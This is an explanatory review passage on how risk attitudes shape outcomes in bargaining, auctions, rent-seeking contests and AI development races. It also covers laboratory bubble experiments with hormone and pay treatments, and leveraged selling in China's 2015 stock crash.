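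In the doctoral thesis *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games* (2024–2025), Brice studies games in which players and chance repeatedly move a token from point to point, and asks whether a game has an equilibrium that gives each player a payoff within a chosen range. This question is undecidable even when the players maximise their average payoffs, which means that no program can answer it correctly for every game.

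Brice proves that the question becomes decidable if every player is either extremely risk-averse or extremely risk-seeking, though answering it may still take a very long time. If all the players are extremely risk-seeking, a program can answer it efficiently. Extreme attitudes to risk probably make the question easier because a player who considers only the best or worst possible outcome needs to know which outcomes are possible, but not their exact probabilities.

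## Theory: contests, auctions and bargaining

A bold player in a coordination game can lead everyone to a better outcome. This is harder when people divide a fixed sum or compete for one prize, because one person's gain is usually another's loss. In these cases, boldness mostly changes who gets what, but it can also waste money or, in a race to build a dangerous technology, put everyone at risk.

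### Bargaining over a safe sum

Two people may share $100 if they agree how to divide it, and get nothing if they don't. John Nash proposed in 1950 that they will choose the division that maximises the product of their gains in utility. Volij and Winter (2002), in *On risk aversion and bargaining outcomes*, list the four requirements that lead to this rule: the players waste nothing, players in identical positions get equal utility, and the outcome stays the same when options nobody chose are removed or when a player's utility function is rescaled.

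Suppose two players are splitting $100. One is risk-neutral, and the other has square-root utility and no other money. If the square-root player gets x dollars, the product of the players' utility gains is √x × (100 − x), which is highest at x = 33.33. The risk-neutral player gets the other $66.67.

The deal itself involves no gamble, and the usual explanation for why attitudes to risk still matter is that talks might break down. At an even split, the risk-neutral player would accept about a 2 percent chance of losing the deal in return for one more dollar, while the square-root player would accept only about 1 percent. The risk-neutral player can therefore hold out for more. Once the risk-neutral player's share reaches $66.67 and the square-root player's falls to $33.33, both would accept about a 1.5 percent chance. Against another square-root player, she would have got $50, so facing a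 more risk-tolerant opponent costs her $16.67, which the opponent gains.

Kihlstrom, Roth and Schmeidler proved in 1981 that this pattern is general. Rausser and Simon (2016), in *Nash bargaining and risk aversion*, restate the theorem: if one player is more risk-averse than another over all possible outcomes, every opponent does better bargaining with her than with the other. The pattern also holds under Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule, which gives both players the same fraction of the utility they would each get from the whole sum. The square-root player would receive $38.20 under that rule.

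The effect shrinks quickly when the stakes are small. With $10,000 in the bank, the square-root player gets $49.97 under Nash's rule. Rausser and Simon also show that caution weakens a bargainer only to the extent that she fears breakdown and other bad outcomes. She can dislike every gamble among good outcomes more than her rival does and still be the tougher bargainer, if she minds the risk of breakdown less.

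Beyond some point, becoming bolder also stops helping a bargainer. If two risk-lovers bargain over a dollar and may agree to gamble for it, under Nash's rule they toss a coin for the whole dollar, however much they love risk. Volij and Winter also try a different theory of choice, in which people distort probabilities and value each dollar equally. In that theory, a risk-lover who becomes bolder gets less when bargaining with another risk-lover.

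### Bargaining over a risky deal

Risk aversion can help a bargainer when the deal might leave her worse off than no deal. Roth and Rothblum (1982) explain in *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes* that the other side then has to offer her better terms to make up for the risk.

Suppose a joint venture can pay only one of two partners, and a draw decides which. The cautious partner must invest all she owns, $36, and ends up with $100 if she wins and nothing if she loses. Her risk-neutral partner invests nothing and profits only if she loses. They bargain over her chance of winning. With square-root utility, she needs a chance of at least 60 percent, because 0.6 × √100 = √36. Nash's rule puts her chance halfway between that minimum and certainty, at 80 percent. If she were risk-neutral, her minimum would be 36 percent and she would get only 68 percent.

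When partners can share a risk, a bolder partner has two effects, which Li, Sun and colleagues separate in *Risk Aversion in the Nash Bargaining Problem with Uncertainty*. She drives a harder bargain, but she also makes a risky deal worth more in total because she can carry more of the risk. Suppose a venture pays $10 on average, and neither partner gets anything if they fail to agree. One partner is a moderate CARA investor with a risk tolerance of 1, like nine of the investors in the ten-share market. The table gives her certainty equivalent under Nash's rule.

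| Variance of the venture's payoff | With a partner like herself | With a risk-neutral partner |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $5.00 | $2.18 |
| 8 | $4.00 | $2.18 |
| 32 | $1.00 | $2.18 |

The risk-neutral partner takes all the risk and pays the other partner a fixed $2.18. This is a good deal for the other partner only if the venture's variance is above about 23.

The theorem also depends on Nash's description of bargaining. Osborne models bargaining as a war of attrition in which players lack information about each other. In his model, a player who becomes more risk-averse can make her opponent worse off, and may want to seem more cautious than she is. *On Risk Aversion in the Rubinstein Bargaining Game* finds that risk aversion can also raise a player's payoff when the two sides take turns making offers, even with full information. A bold bargainer's advantage is therefore most secure when the sum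 being divided carries no risk, is large relative to the other side's wealth, and is lost if talks fail.

### Auctions

In a first-price auction, bidders submit secret bids, and the highest bidder wins and pays her bid. Suppose there are two bidders, and the item's value to each is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. If the rival bids half her value, a bid of b wins with probability 2b. A risk-neutral bidder with value v then maximises 2b × (v − b) by bidding v/2. If both bidders have square-root utility and the rival bids two thirds of her value, a bid of b wins with probability 1.5b. The bidder then maximises 1.5b × √(v − b) by bidding 2v/3.

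EconPort's *Bayesian Nash Equilibrium in First-Price Auctions* gives the equilibrium bid with N bidders as (N − 1)v / (N − 1 + r), where v is the item's value to the bidder and r is the exponent in the bidder's utility function, 1 for risk-neutral bidders and ½ for square-root ones. A higher bid works like insurance, because the bidder gives up some profit from winning to reduce the chance of getting nothing.

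The seller gains from this caution. The higher of the two values averages 2/3, so the seller receives 1/3 on average from risk-neutral bidders and 4/9 from square-root bidders. In an open auction with rising bids, the item sells for the second-highest value, which averages 1/3 whatever the bidders' attitudes to risk. *Revenue Variance Minimization* (2024) traces this comparison to several papers from the early 1980s. According to *Prior-independent Auctions for Risk-averse Agents* (2013), Matthews showed in 1987 that CARA bidders like the two formats equally, even though they pay more on average in the first-price auction.

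In a mixed population, a risk-neutral bidder still bids half her value, because her chance of winning stays proportional to her bid, but she wins less often against a cautious rival. With a value of 0.6, she bids 0.3 and wins 60 percent of the time against another risk-neutral bidder, but only 45 percent of the time against a square-root bidder. Her expected profit falls from 0.18 to 0.135. Moderate participants in a first-price auction therefore do worse against cautious rivals and better against bold ones, the opposite of what happens when they bargain over a safe sum.

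When the two types of bidder mix, some items also go to the person who values them less. A square-root bidder with a value of 0.5 bids 0.33 and beats a risk-neutral bidder who values the item at 0.6. With one bidder of each type, this happens in one auction in eight, though the average loss is only about 1.6 percent of the value produced by always giving the item to the bidder who values it most.

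Gentry, Li and Lu (2015) prove in *Existence of Monotone Equilibrium in First Price Auctions with Private Risk Aversion* that equilibrium bids rise with risk aversion even if each bidder's value, wealth and attitude to risk are secret. They also describe Pevnitskaya's work on auctions that cost money to enter. People who choose to enter these auctions are more risk-tolerant, so they bid less than a random group would.

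More risk-averse bidders bid less when the prize itself is risky, such as an oil field of unknown size. *On Risk Aversion in Auctions* (Pease and Whitmeyer, 2026) shows this for second-price auctions, in which the winner pays the second-highest bid. One share from the ten-share market has an average payoff of 100 and a variance of 20. In a second-price auction for that share, an investor who owns no shares bids her certainty equivalent, which is 90 with a risk tolerance of 1 and about 99 with a tolerance of 11. A single bold bidder among moderates therefore wins but pays only 90, and the price rises to about 99 only if there is a second bold bidder.

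### Lottery contests

Losing bidders in these auctions pay nothing, but lobbyists and litigants usually spend their money whether or not they win. Economists often model such competition as a lottery contest, in which each contestant's chance of winning equals her share of total spending. With a prize of $100, two risk-neutral contestants spend $25 each, and ten spend $9 each.

*Risk Aversion in Rent-Seeking and Rent-Augmenting Games* (Konrad and Schlesinger, 1997) shows that risk aversion can either raise or lower how much people spend trying to win a prize. Spending makes winning more likely, which appeals to someone who fears losing, but it also leaves her poorer if she loses. The paper finds a clear effect only for spending that makes the prize bigger. Risk aversion always reduces this spending, because a bigger prize widens the gap between winning and losing.

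*Risk-aversion and prudence in rent-seeking games* proves that in a contest between two identical contestants, risk aversion reduces spending exactly when the contestants are prudent. Contestants are prudent if their marginal utility, plotted against wealth, curves upward (u‴ > 0). Those who use the entropic measure are prudent whether they like or dislike risk. The table shows total spending on the $100 prize when all contestants have the same β.

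| Contestants | Two contestants | Ten contestants |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-averse (β = −0.02) | $38 | $43 |
| Risk-neutral | $50 | $90 |
| Risk-seeking (β = 0.02) | $38 | $175 |

Two risk-seekers spend no more than two risk-averse people. A risk-seeker cares most about her best outcome, and money spent on the contest makes that outcome smaller. With ten contestants, however, each will probably lose, and a risk-seeker puts little value on the money she would have kept if she loses. Each of the ten loses $7.54 on average, yet by the entropic formula each values taking part at $7.16. Whether this is waste depends on whether one counts money or certainty equivalents, as with the split in the coordination game.

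Jindapon and Whaley (2015), in *Risk lovers and the rent over-investment puzzle*, study risk-lovers who differ from one another. They prove that imprudent risk-lovers (those with u‴ < 0) spend more than risk-neutral contestants would. They also show that many risk-lovers can together spend the full value of the prize.

A single risk-seeker can hurt moderate contestants too. If one of the ten risk-neutral contestants becomes risk-seeking, with β = 0.02, she raises her spending from $9 to about $23. The other nine cut theirs to $7.62 each, and their expected profit drops from $1.00 to $0.69. The risk-seeker's expected profit rises to $2.09 because her heavy spending discourages the others. In a two-person contest, however, a risk-neutral player does better against a risk-seeker than against another risk-neutral player, with an expected profit of $30 instead of $25.

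### When only the best result counts

In a patent race or a sales competition, contestants may also choose how much risk to take. Someone who gets nothing for second place has little to lose from a risky strategy, so people often assume that such competitions favour risk-takers.

Dekel and Scotchmer (1999), in *On the Evolution of Attitudes towards Risk in Winner-Take-All Games*, tested this idea with a model in which each player inherits a choice of lottery from its parent. Players meet in random groups, and the one with the highest outcome supplies all the group's offspring. In one example, a safe option always pays 1, while a gamble pays 2.5 a third of the time and 0.25 otherwise, so it also averages 1. In pairs, the safe option beats the gamble two thirds of the time and takes over the population. But in groups of five or more, gamblers win more often than their share of the group, however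 many there are, because one lucky gambler beats all the safe players.

In small groups, the kind of gamble matters more than its riskiness. A gamble that pays 1.5 two thirds of the time and nothing otherwise has the same average as a safe payoff of 1, but it beats the safe option even in groups of two. In large groups, selection favours the option more likely to produce the highest results, a property Dekel and Scotchmer call tail dominance.

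The effect is weaker when the whole population competes at once and a single winner supplies the next generation, although they expected it to be at least as strong. Suppose one option pays 1 or 2 with equal chances and another pays 0 or 2. In a large population, somebody nearly always gets 2, so the lower payoffs almost never affect who wins, and neither option drives out the other. A gamble is certain to win only if its best outcomes are higher than anything the alternative can pay. The gamblers in an earlier section who staked everything meet this condition, but only when they bet on separate coin tosses.

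Competition can also lead people who do not prefer risk to take it. Hvide (2002), in *Tournament Rewards and Risk Taking*, studies workers who choose both how hard to work and how variable their output will be, with the higher prize going to whoever produces more. In equilibrium, they take too much risk and work too little. When luck largely decides the winner, extra effort rarely changes the result, so evenly matched workers can make their output more variable and work less. Hvide proposes giving the top prize to the worker with the "most moderate" output, which can sustain low risk and high effort.

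Winner-take-all prizes can still be a good idea. Kim, Krishna and Ryvkin (2023), in *Choosing Your Own Luck*, find that giving the whole prize budget to the top performer maximises effort even when contestants choose their own risks. Confidence can also discourage gambling, because contestants who think they are ahead have less reason to want luck to decide the outcome. Jacober and Santos-Pinto (2025), in *Less Risk, More Effort*, show that people who overestimate their ability may take less risk and work harder than rivals who judge theirs accurately.

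### Races with a shared disaster

In a race to build a dangerous technology, the winner's carelessness can harm everyone, whereas a reckless contestant in other contests usually risks only her own money. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of capability minus s wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

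A team gets utility 1 if its own AI works, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI works. The parameter e is enmity, or how much a team minds a rival's success, and it is the same for all teams. Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But the cut also makes disaster more likely by ε if the team wins, which happens 1/n of the time. The two effects balance at

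s = µ / (en)

or at full safety if that number is above 1. With µ = 1 and e = 1, the chance of disaster is 50 percent with two teams and 80 percent with five. Knowing more makes the race more dangerous. If two teams learn their capabilities, the chance of disaster rises to 67 percent.

The model has no separate parameter for risk attitude, but e can represent one. Suppose a team's own success is worth 100 to it, a rival's success 25 and a disaster 0. A risk-neutral team then has e = 0.75. With square-root utility, the rival's success is worth half as much as the team's own, so e = 0.5. With u(w) = w², e is about 0.94. A risk-seeking team therefore behaves exactly like a more hostile one. Armstrong and colleagues mention unequal enmity as a possible refinement, and solving the model for two teams with different values of e shows what mixed risk attitudes would do:

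| The two teams | Safety levels | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Both square-root | 1 and 1 | 0% |
| Square-root and risk-seeking | 0.80 and 0.71 | 25% |
| Both risk-neutral | 0.67 and 0.67 | 33% |
| Risk-neutral and risk-seeking | 0.63 and 0.59 | 39% |
| Both risk-seeking | 0.53 and 0.53 | 47% |

A risk-neutral team is less careful against a risk-seeking rival than against another risk-neutral team, and the chance of disaster rises from 33 to 39 percent. But pairing a cautious team with a risk-seeking one is safer than pairing two moderate teams. The risk-seeking team wins more often against a cautious rival, so it has more to lose from its own carelessness. In the fragile shared resource, by contrast, a mixed group was in more danger than a group of moderates.

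Enmity and risk tolerance still need different remedies. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust between teams, which would reduce enmity but leave risk tolerance unchanged. Sharing the winner's gains would help with both. If a rival's success were worth 50 instead of 25, the chance of disaster with two risk-seeking teams would fall from 47 to 33 percent. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) builds on the same model to study a promise to share very large profits, and it also describes preferences in terms of enmity.

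Other race models vary something else again:

- In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), teams differ in strategy. Some always take precautions and others never do, and a disaster wipes out only the risk-takers' own gains.
- In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), competitors can differ in how safe they believe their own AI would be, or in how much they invest in safety. The difference in beliefs is a matter of optimism, and better evidence could remove it.
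- In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), what varies is how far the two firms' capabilities exceed a slowly rising safety threshold. Evenly matched firms pause when they are a little above it and race when they are far above it, where each further step adds no more danger than the one before.
- *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) divides the incentive to race into impatience, the danger that each firm imposes on others, and the prize for beating them.

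None of these four models gives competitors different attitudes to the same known risk. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) examines people's own risk preferences, but in a game where a setback affects only the winner.

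## Laboratory experiments with human traders and players

Experimenters cannot make a person bolder without changing anything else, as a theorist can with an investor in a model. Some experimenters randomly assign traders to a treatment that might make them bolder, such as a change in hormone levels or pay. Others measure people's risk attitudes first and then compare bold traders with cautious ones. Random assignment gives better evidence about causes, but the treatments often change people's beliefs or incentives instead of their attitude to risk.

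### How to make and measure a bubble

Most of these studies use a market design that Vernon Smith, Gerry Suchanek and Arlington Williams introduced in 1988. In *The Bull of Wall Street* (2018), Nadler, Jiao and colleagues used a version in which each share pays either 18 cents or nothing, with equal probability, at the end of each of 12 periods. The average payment is 9 cents, so the share's fundamental value (the expected total of its remaining payments) starts at $1.08 and falls by 9 cents each period until the share is worthless. Traders receive cash, shares and a table of these values, then trade with each other for real money.

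A bubble is a price above fundamental value. Suppose the price stays at 90 cents for eight periods and then falls to 36 cents, the fundamental value in the ninth. The share starts out 18 cents too cheap and ends up 45 cents too expensive, although its price never rises. Researchers describe such a path with several measures:

- Amplitude is the largest gap between price and fundamental value, here 45 cents, usually scaled so that different markets can be compared.
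- Duration is the number of periods in a row over which the gap grows, here seven.
- Positive deviation is the sum of the overpricing in all periods, here 135 cents.
- Turnover is the number of trades divided by the number of shares.

In a typical session, prices start too low and then climb well above fundamental value. The bubble shrinks when the same people play again.

Differences in risk aversion cannot produce this pattern on their own. A risk-averse trader who plans to keep a share to the end will pay less than its fundamental value, and a risk-neutral one will pay exactly that value. Replacing cautious traders with less cautious ones should therefore bring prices closer to fundamental value. A trader who paid 50 percent more than fundamental value without hoping to resell would have to value an even chance of 18 cents, worth 9 cents on average, at 13.5 cents. Traders who are less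 risk-seeking than this overpay because they expect to sell at a higher price, or because they have not understood that the value is falling.

Some bubbles are too large for even a strong taste for gambling to explain. *Does risk sorting explain bubbles?* (Kiss, Kóczy and colleagues, 2019) describes a 2001 experiment by Lei, Noussair and Plott that made speculation impossible, yet prices still rose above the most a share could pay.

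### Changing traders' hormones

Nadler and colleagues gave 140 men a gel the evening before they traded. The gel contained testosterone for the 84 traders in ten markets and was a placebo for the 56 traders in the other seven. Neither the traders nor the staff knew who had received testosterone, and the traders guessed no better than chance. The testosterone gel raised average testosterone by 63 percent, to near the top of the normal range for men.

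Over three rounds of trading, bubble amplitude was 114 percent larger in the testosterone markets, and the overpricing grew for about a period and a half longer. Turnover was about the same in both groups of markets. In the first round, traders given testosterone bid 78 cents for a share on average, against 53 cents in the placebo markets. By the third round the gap in bids had shrunk to 5 cents, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

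This is good evidence that testosterone inflated prices in these markets, but not that it did so by making the men more tolerant of risk. Nadler and colleagues did not measure risk attitudes separately, and several of their results suggest a change in beliefs. After a price rise in the first round, treated traders raised their bids by 22 cents on average, while placebo traders did not significantly raise theirs. Treated traders also tended to find prices lower than they had expected, and thought that other people were bidding too little, even though prices were higher in their markets than in the placebo markets.

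The bubbles did not make the traders poorer as a group. The money in each market came from starting cash and share payments, neither of which depended on prices, so any money one trader lost by overpaying went to another. Within the treated markets, men with more of a hormone that the body makes from testosterone tended to earn more than their rivals, with a correlation of 0.26. But the researchers made many such comparisons after the fact and did not correct for their number. Every trader in a market had the same treatment, so the experiment cannot show how a few treated traders would affect untreated ones.

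Cueva, Roberts and colleagues (2015), in *Cortisol and testosterone increase financial risk taking and may destabilize markets*, did more to separate risk attitudes from beliefs. They gave young men either testosterone or the stress hormone cortisol, and tested each man once on the hormone and once on a placebo. Playing alone, each man divided money between two stocks with computer-generated prices and predicted each stock's next price.

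Cortisol raised investment in the more volatile stock by 70 percent among 29 men, and testosterone raised it by 46 percent among 36. Neither hormone significantly changed profits or investment in the calmer stock. The men on testosterone predicted larger price rises, and once the researchers controlled for these predictions, the hormone no longer had a clear effect on investment. Cortisol did not change the predictions, so it seems to have acted on willingness to take risks.

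If testosterone mainly makes people optimistic, the traders who produced bubbles in the gel experiment were more like Geanakoplos's optimistic buyers than like investors who merely tolerate more risk. Cortisol is a better candidate for changing risk tolerance, but Cueva and colleagues did not give it to people who were trading with one another. Their evidence about unstable markets is a correlation, despite their paper's title. It comes from a separate study in which 142 people traded in 15 markets without taking any hormone. In markets where some or all of the traders were men, groups with more cortisol before trading produced larger price deviations. There was no such relationship in the all-female markets, and testosterone did not predict price deviations in any market.

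The researchers also excluded one man from each hormone analysis. One had earned eight or nine times as much as anyone else and later admitted to being an experienced gambler. The other had invested nearly twice as much in the volatile stock as the next boldest participant. Excluding such people is a reasonable way to stop one person from determining the result of a small study, but it means the averages describe ordinary young men and not the extreme risk-takers who might move a market most.

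A short burst of cortisol may also affect people differently from weeks of stress. *Understanding Risky Behavior* describes an eight-day trial with 36 people, which tested whether a brief rise in cortisol encourages risk-taking and a lasting one discourages it. According to Nadler and colleagues, the lasting rise made people more risk-averse. If the same happens to professional traders, a long crisis could make many of them cautious at once, much as the value-at-risk limits described earlier make many banks sell at once.

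*Novelty, Stress, and Biological Roots in Human Market Behavior* reports that Zethraeus gave 200 women oestrogen or testosterone and detected no significant change in their behaviour. Both trading experiments tested hormones only on men, so this result does not directly contradict their findings, but it is a reason not to generalise from them.

### Changing traders' pay

Many fund managers share in their clients' profits but not in their losses. *Do option-like incentives induce overvaluation?* (Holmen, Kirchler and Kleinlercher, 2014) tested how such pay affects prices in 18 markets with ten students each. Every student started with 40 shares and 2,000 units of play money. At the end, a share would pay 65 units with a probability of 20 percent and 15 units otherwise, so its fundamental value was always 25.

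Under linear pay, students earned €0.50 for every 100 units of final wealth. Under option-like pay, they received €8 plus about €2.19 for every 100 units above 3,000, and they still received the €8 if they finished below that. Someone who never traded would earn €15 on average under either scheme. Holmen and colleagues ran six markets with linear pay, six with option-like pay, and six in which half the traders had each kind.

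| Pay | Median overpricing | Lowest and highest market |
|---|---|---|
| Linear for everyone | −0.2% | −11% and 52% |
| Half linear, half option-like | 25.5% | 7% and 40% |
| Option-like for everyone | 50.9% | 30% and 77% |

Option-like pay changed the students' incentives without changing their taste for risk. In the mixed markets, a test before trading found no significant difference in risk aversion between the two groups, but those with option-like pay ended up with about 51 shares each, compared with 28 for the others. They were not confused either, since a risk-neutral person with option-like pay would buy at any price up to 39.40, 58 percent above fundamental value, and prices came close to that.

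The mixed markets come closest in these experiments to a population of moderate and bold traders. Their prices lay halfway between those in the other two kinds of market, but with six markets of each kind, the difference from the all-linear markets could be due to chance. Prices were no more volatile in one kind of market than in another, which fits the ten-share market described earlier.

The traders with linear pay were not obviously worse off. If one of them sells 12 shares to a trader with option-like pay at 31.37, the median price in the mixed markets, the seller's expected earnings rise from €15 to €15.38 and the buyer's from €15 to €16.77. But the buyer's portfolio is worth 76 units less on average. The experimenter pays for this in the laboratory, but Holmen and colleagues point out that in a real fund the clients would. They add that inflated prices can misdirect investment in the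 wider economy, an effect that their experiment did not include.

### Sorting traders by risk attitude

Kiss and colleagues came closer to testing risk attitude itself. They let 96 students in Budapest bet any part of 1,489 tokens on the colour of a ball, with a 50% chance of winning 2.5 times the stake. Without telling the students, they then sorted them into markets by the size of their bets, with the eight who bet the most in one market, the next eight in another, and so on. In each of the 12 markets, the students traded a share whose fundamental value fell from 1,800 tokens to zero over 15 periods.

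| Markets | Average share of tokens bet | Average positive deviation | Lowest and highest market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boldest three | 73% | 2,772 | 1,795 and 4,180 |
| Next three | 46% | 1,274 | 111 and 2,750 |
| Next three | 30% | 4,647 | 620 and 7,180 |
| Most cautious three | 11% | 674 | 330 and 1,272 |

Each of the three boldest markets had a larger bubble than any of the three most cautious markets. Kiss and colleagues report this difference as statistically significant, with a p-value just under 0.05, but that figure relies on an approximation that works poorly in samples this small. Even if boldness made no difference, there would be a one in ten chance that every market in one group had a larger bubble than every market in the other.

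The largest bubbles were in the third row of the table, among fairly cautious students. Kiss and colleagues left that row out of some comparisons because two of its markets never crashed, but that is a poor reason to exclude it when asking who produces bubbles. Across all 12 markets, the rank correlation between boldness and positive deviation is about 0.3, which could easily arise by chance.

Averaged over all periods, prices in the cautious markets were further from fundamental value than prices in the boldest markets, at 93 tokens below it compared with 37 tokens above. However, prices in the boldest markets strayed further in both directions, and the highs and lows partly cancel in the average. Neither difference was large enough to rule out chance.

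The individual orders give somewhat better support for the idea that risk-tolerant traders push prices up. Students with higher risk tolerance offered to buy at prices further above fundamental value, though they did not ask for higher prices when selling. The published version, *Does risk sorting explain overpricing in experimental asset markets?* (Kiss, Kóczy and colleagues, 2022), again reports more overpricing in the markets with the most risk-tolerant traders, but adds that not all overpricing is a bubble.

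Other studies of the same question have reached different conclusions. Kiss and colleagues report in their literature review that Breaban and Noussair found in 2015 that prices were lower when a market's traders were more risk-averse on average, and that risk-averse traders were more likely to sell. Bosch-Rosa and colleagues found a similar relationship for some measures of bubbles, but Cueva and Rustichini found that risk aversion predicted bubbles poorly. In a 2017 doctoral thesis, Dirk-Jan Janssen also sorted traders into markets by risk tolerance, and found no convincing link with prices. His study was not an exact replication, because he used a different test of risk attitude, gave all traders the same starting cash and shares, and restored these after every period. But it does show that the effect is not robust to changes in the design.

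Sorting also removes most of the differences within a market, so it cannot show what happens when bold and cautious people trade together. Some studies have mixed people who differ in other ways. Cueva and Rustichini found that prices stayed closer to fundamental value in markets with both men and women than in single-sex markets. Hanaki and colleagues found the opposite for cognitive ability, with more mispricing in mixed groups than in groups of similar ability, whether high or low.

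Eckel and Füllbrunn found larger bubbles in all-male markets than in all-female ones. They had expected this because men tend to take more risks. In a later study, the difference disappeared when traders could not see who else was in the market. Traders' expectations of one another may therefore have mattered more than their own attitudes to risk.

### How well the tests measure risk attitude

Comparisons like these depend on the test used to classify people as bold or cautious. Fellner and Maciejovsky (2007), in *Risk attitude and market behavior*, analysed 26 markets with 280 participants and found that people who avoided risk in a series of lottery choices also traded less. This could help explain bubbles in mixed groups. If cautious people sell early and then stop trading, the remaining bold traders set the price, though the study did not show that this happened.

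An earlier version of the paper, Fellner-Röhling and Maciejovsky's *Risk Attitude and Market Behavior* (2002), includes a second test, which asked participants for their certainty equivalents for given gambles. In theory, both tests measure risk attitude, but their results were only weakly correlated, and the certainty equivalents did not predict trading at all. A researcher who had used only the second test would have concluded that risk attitude is unrelated to trading.

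People may also think about risk differently than the tests assume. Huber, Palan and Zeisberger (2017) note in *Does Investor Risk Perception Drive Asset Prices in Markets?* that perceived risk depends more on the chance of losing money than on variance. Someone may therefore refuse a gamble with a high chance of a small loss but accept one with a small chance of a large loss, even if both have the same mean and variance.

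The small stakes are a further problem. At the exchange rate that Kiss and colleagues used, a student who bet all 1,489 tokens risked about €1.60, and the eight most cautious students risked an average of 4 cents each. A utility function with a curve slight enough to describe decisions about a job or a pension is almost straight over such small amounts, so nearly everyone should have bet everything. The cautious students must have had another reason for betting less, such as a dislike of losing, which may not affect decisions about larger sums.

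The bet cannot distinguish students who like risk for its own sake from those who are risk-neutral. Each token staked returned 1.25 tokens on average, so a risk-neutral student would also have bet everything. The American survey described in the first section had the same limitation. The "bold" markets may therefore have contained mostly people close to risk-neutral, and how true risk-seekers behave in this kind of market is still unknown.

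The markets were also small and simple. With eight or ten traders, one confused person can move the price a great deal. Students in the Budapest and option-pay experiments could not borrow, so no lender could force them to sell. These experiments can therefore test whether bold traders bid prices up, but not whether forced selling makes a later fall in prices worse.

### Bargaining, coordination and shared resources

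Experiments with games have an advantage over experiments with markets because the theory often makes sharper predictions. Risk aversion should hurt a bargainer who is dividing a safe sum, but help one whose deal might leave her worse off than no deal. In *Risk Aversion in Bargaining* (1988), Murnighan, Roth and Schoumaker reported both effects in the laboratory, but they were modest and may have mattered less than bargainers' tendency to settle on an obvious division such as equal shares. In contests, risk aversion could theoretically raise or lower spending. In *Risk Aversion and Rent-Seeking* (1991), Millner and Pratt found that less risk-averse participants spent more.

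The evidence on coordination is thinner. Before the trading began in Budapest, Kiss and colleagues had their 96 students play a stag hunt, a coordination game of the kind described earlier. The size of a student's bet on the ball correlated at only 0.16 with her choice in this game, which could be due to chance. The same bet correlated at 0.52 with a second bet, made without knowing how many balls there were of each colour.

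So people who bet on the draw of a ball do not necessarily take risks that depend on a stranger's choice. The split population in Mohammadi and colleagues' model, where risk-seekers choose the risky action and cautious players choose the safe one, requires that people who take the first kind of risk also take the second. However, a single choice with a single partner is a weak test of this, since a player's beliefs about her partner also affect her choice.

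In *Defaults*, Montero-Porras, Suchon and colleagues (2024) put 412 people into groups of four and let each person take between 1 and 30 tokens from a common pool in each of ten rounds. A group that takes X tokens in total earns 2.3X − 0.025X², which the players share in proportion to what they took. The group earns the most if each player takes 11.5 tokens and nothing if each takes 23. Players who care only about their own earnings take about 18 each in equilibrium.

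Before the game, each person chose one of six gambles, from a sure payment to a very risky one. This choice did not significantly predict how much people took overall. Montero-Porras and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which risk-averse people took less, so the evidence is mixed here too. Unlike the fragile resource in Hota and colleagues' theory, the pool in this game cannot collapse at random, and players are uncertain only about what the others will do.

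Risk attitude did make a difference when the screen showed a default amount. For the first five rounds, the default was 11 tokens for some groups and 23 for others, and players could change it. The table compares players who had chosen one of the three safer gambles with those who had chosen one of the three riskier ones. The last two columns show what each player would earn per round if all four took the average amount for their type.

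| Default | Taken by cautious players | Taken by bold players | Earnings in a cautious group | Earnings in a bold group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 tokens | 14.6 | 16.4 | 12.3 | 10.8 |
| 23 tokens | 19.2 | 17.9 | 7.4 | 9.2 |

Cautious people stayed closer to the default they saw, perhaps because it seemed safe. They therefore did less damage to the pool than bold people when the default was low, and more when it was high. The statistical test seems to count each round as separate evidence although the same people played all five, so the difference is less certain than it looks from the reported p-values.

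## Evidence from real markets and from large trading failures

Unlike the students in most of these experiments, hundreds of thousands of Chinese investors traded with borrowed money in 2015. Researchers obtained daily records of what each investor owned, owed and traded. These records are good evidence about forced selling but weaker evidence about attitudes to risk, because someone who borrows to buy shares may be comfortable with risk, optimistic about prices, or counting on the lender to bear some of the losses.

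### Borrowers near their limits in China

The Shanghai share index rose from about 3,100 in January 2015 to 5,166 in mid-June, then fell to 3,663 by the end of July. Bian, He and colleagues (2018), in *Leverage-Induced Fire Sales and Stock Market Crashes*, followed two groups of borrowers from May to July. The first group borrowed from regulated brokers, who could take over an account once its assets exceeded 4.33 times the customer's own money. The second group borrowed through unregulated online platforms (shadow lenders) and negotiated individual limits, often 10 times their own money.

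The average brokerage account held assets worth 1.4 times the investor's own money, compared with 6.6 times for the average shadow-lender account. At these averages, a brokerage customer would reach her limit on this ratio only after her assets fell by 63 percent, while a shadow borrower with a limit of 10 would reach hers after a fall of less than 6 percent. Most shadow borrowers were safer than the average suggests, because a few extreme accounts pulled it up.

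Bian and colleagues measured how far each account was from its limit in standard deviations of its daily returns. They compared investors who owned the same stock on the same day and allowed for each account's usual rate of selling, so neither bad news about a company nor a general habit of selling can explain the results. Investors two to three standard deviations from their limits sold an extra 6.4 percent of their holdings a day compared with investors without debt. In accounts past their limits, which the lenders now controlled, the extra selling was 19 percent. The effect was two to three times stronger on days when the market fell.

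A lender who takes over an account has little reason to sell carefully. If the assets are worth 10 times the borrower's own money, the loan equals 90 percent of the assets' value. The lender can sell them for almost 10 percent less than they are worth and still recover the whole loan, because the borrower bears the loss.

*Margin Trading and Leverage Management* (Bian, Da and colleagues, 2021), a later paper on the same episode, compares shadow borrowers with brokerage customers. It finds that shadow borrowers within one standard deviation of their limits sold an extra 19 percent of their holdings a day, compared with 5 percent for brokerage customers. The two rates were similar once accounts had passed their limits.

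### Whether limits or preferences drove the selling

Investors might have sold after losses even without a limit, as the bold investor in the two-investor market did to restore her preferred mix of stock and debt. But such an investor also buys after gains, and the Chinese borrowers did not buy significantly more when gains moved them away from their limits. Among shadow borrowers with similar leverage, those with tighter limits sold more.

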